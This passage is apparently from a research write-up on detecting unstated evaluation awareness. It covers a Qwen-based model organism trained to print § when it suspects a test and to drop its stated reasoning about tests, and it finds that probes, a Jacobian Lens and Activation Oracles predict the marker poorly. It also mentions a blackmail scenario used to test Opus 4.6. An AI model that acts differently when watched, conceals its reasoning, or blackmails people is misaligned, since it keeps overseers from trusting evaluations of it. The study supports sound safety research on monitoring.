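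1. They trained the model on 164,470 invented documents about a company called Guild AI, whose "X100" models print § whenever they believe someone is evaluating them.
2. The model learned the habit but reasoned at length about tests and the marker. The researchers collected benchmark runs with the marker and real users' requests without it, and had another model edit this reasoning out. They trained the organism to imitate 5,000 of the edited runs.
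3. They trained it on 31,644 pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. The preferred output in each pair was an edited run. The rejected one contained the original reasoning, and in half of the pairs it also used the marker wrongly.

Across 16 sets of prompts, the share of traces containing a suspicion that the user was testing the model fell from 8.8% in the original Qwen to 0.3% in the organism. The share describing the question as test-like fell from 10.1% to 3.4%. A human annotator agreed with the judge that produced these counts on 47 of 50 traces.

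To validate the marker, the researchers compared it with what the original Qwen wrote about the same prompts. They also changed the system prompt to tell the organism whether it was being evaluated. Normally, the system prompt said only that the organism was an X100 model. The table gives results for six sets.

| Prompts | Original Qwen suspected a test / called the question test-like | Organism printed §, told nothing about evaluation | Told it was being evaluated | Told it was not |
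|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, academic questions | 0.0% / 34.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| BBH, reasoning puzzles | 1.5% / 44.5% | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 14.0% / 0.5% | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| Triggers, harmful tasks with hints of a test | 27.0% / 8.0% | 4.8% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Agentic Misalignment, simulated companies | 13.5% / 4.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| WildChat, real users' requests | 9.5% / 7.5% | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

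The last two columns are good evidence that the marker depends on more than format. The same MMLU questions produced it almost always or almost never, depending on one sentence in the system prompt. But in those conditions the organism only had to apply a learned rule to a fact it had been told. The marker matters most when the organism hasn't been told that fact, and in those cases it seems to depend on how the question looks.

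Across 3,176 prompts, the organism printed § on 72.4% of those that the original Qwen had called test-like, compared with 16.5% of the others. The relationship was slightly reversed for suspicion of the user's intent. The organism printed § on 10.6% of the prompts where Qwen had expressed such suspicion and 23.7% of the rest. When the organism was told that it was deployed with a business customer, the share of MMLU questions on which it printed § fell only to 98.3%. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still face an evaluation, but the organism could also be responding strongly to multiple-choice questions.

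The marker therefore works worst on tests that mislead the model, such as a simulated company presented as real. A multiple-choice physics question involves no such deception. The organism almost never marked the simulated companies, even when the system prompt announced an evaluation, so a missing § there can't show that the organism failed to recognise the test. Donnelly and colleagues consider these scenarios too different from the training data.

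Even on MMLU, the marker doesn't establish whether Qwen recognises tests without saying so. Qwen called about a third of the questions test-like, and the organism marked nearly all of them. The extra markers could come from recognition that Qwen left unstated, or from a habit of adding § to anything with four options.

### The Jacobian Lens and Activation Oracles

The researchers then tested whether three kinds of tool could predict the marker from activations recorded before the organism printed it. They built all the tools on the original Qwen so that none could learn what § meant. Ten were linear probes, four built from contrasting prompts, including the 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used, and six from sentences in which Qwen had mentioned a test.

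The Jacobian Lens is related to the logit lens, but it includes an estimate of what the later layers would do to an intermediate activation. Researchers measure how small changes to the activation at layer ℓ change the activation at the end of the model, then average over many prompts and tokens. The result is a matrix J_ℓ, which they use as follows:

word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J_ℓ h))

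Here h is the activation and norm rescales the vector. W and softmax then turn it into token probabilities, as in the logit lens.

Suppose an activation is (1, 2), where the first number is the score for "test" and the second is the score for "customer". Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives "test" a probability of 27%. If the later layers typically swap the two numbers and halve the one that moves into second place, the Jacobian Lens reads (2, 0.5) and gives "test" 82%. Donnelly and colleagues used 22 measures, each of which added up the probability of words such as "benchmark" and "graded", added up the probability of words such as "production" and "customer", or compared the two groups.

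An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model that researchers train to answer plain-language questions about an activation, which they insert into the copy's first layer. A natural language autoencoder, by contrast, only writes a description of the activation. Here, the researchers asked the oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. They compared the scores of the two possible answers and tried both orders, in case an answer's position affected its score.

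### How well the tools predicted the marker

The tools did best just before the organism began its reasoning. The table shows the AUROC of each tool's best version at that point on four sets of prompts. EvalAwareBench consists of harmful requests that researchers can edit to add or remove signs of a test.

| Tool | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten probes | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
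| Best of 22 Jacobian Lens readouts | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Best Activation Oracle readout | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

The medians for the ten probes ranged from 0.445 to 0.661. The corresponding 95th percentile for 12 directions unrelated to evaluation was 0.692, so even the best probe didn't clearly beat an arbitrary direction. The original Qwen, without the oracle's training, reached a median of 0.580 with its own best readout, not far below the oracle's 0.632.

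The BBH column is also unreliable, because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the marker with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians for the same three tools fall to 0.527, 0.657 and 0.562. The lens still did well on real users' requests, but no tool did better than chance on Triggers.

These results make it harder to trust a tool's estimate of unstated recognition when there is nothing to check it against. Anthropic made such an estimate for Opus 4.6 in the blackmail scenario by taking 50 random tokens from each transcript and having an Activation Oracle describe the activation at each one. It counted a transcript as aware if any description mentioned awareness of an evaluation. The rate was very high. Steering against the testing vector nearly eliminated stated awareness, while the oracle's rate fell substantially but remained fairly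 high.

Counting a transcript when the oracle mentions an evaluation for just one token in 50 can easily produce false alarms. If the oracle wrongly mentioned an evaluation for 2% of tokens, and the errors were independent, it would flag 64% of transcripts in which the model recognised nothing. The fall under steering suggests that the oracle detects something related to testing, but the absolute rate means little without the same measurement on real conversations. Donnelly and colleagues' scores don't apply directly to Anthropic's oracle, because it wrote free descriptions instead of answering a fixed question.

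### Why the tools may have failed

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that current tools do not reliably detect unstated recognition. Their results show that none of the tools reliably predicts the marker. It is less certain whether the tools also miss recognition itself, because the marker may be a noisy label for it and training may have changed what the tools were built to read.

The organism samples its text randomly, so it could mark a prompt in one run and not in the next. The researchers used one run per prompt as the label because marker rates were stable when they repeated 200 prompts eight times. But the rate for a whole set can be stable even if the labels for individual prompts change between runs. On EvalAwareBench, the rate averaged 11.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points between repeats. The expected standard deviation would be not much higher, about 2.3 points,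 if every prompt had the same 11.9% chance of a marker in each run.

On BBH, the same calculation gives 3.4 points, but the actual figure was 1.1, so the labels there are more consistent. Eight repeats give only a rough estimate, but chance could account for many of the EvalAwareBench labels, which would limit how well any detector could predict them. If half of the prompts had a 20% chance of a marker and the other half had a 4% chance, even a detector that separated the two groups perfectly would reach an AUROC of only 0.69.

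Timing could also lower the scores. The organism might recognise a test only halfway through its reasoning, so a tool that reads the activations before the reasoning starts would have nothing to detect. But scores were mostly near chance at later points too, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

The tools also came from the original Qwen, and the organism had since gone through three rounds of training, one of which specifically rewarded leaving out statements about tests. The Jacobian Lens may be especially vulnerable to this mismatch because it estimates which words an activation is likely to lead to. If training weakened the link between recognising a test and words like "benchmark", the lens could miss recognition that still existed in another form.

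The steering results show that the original representation didn't disappear completely. Adding the direction from the 16 pairs of sentences raised the organism's marker rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%. Yet when used as a probe just before the reasoning, the same direction had a median AUROC of 0.485, which is close to chance. Without steering, something other than this direction may determine whether the organism prints the marker.

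A probe trained on the organism's own activations, with the marker as its label, could help separate these explanations. If it succeeded on new kinds of prompts where the original probes failed, the information would be present in a form those probes couldn't detect. If it also failed, noisy labels would become a more likely explanation, and running each prompt several times would show how predictable the marker is.
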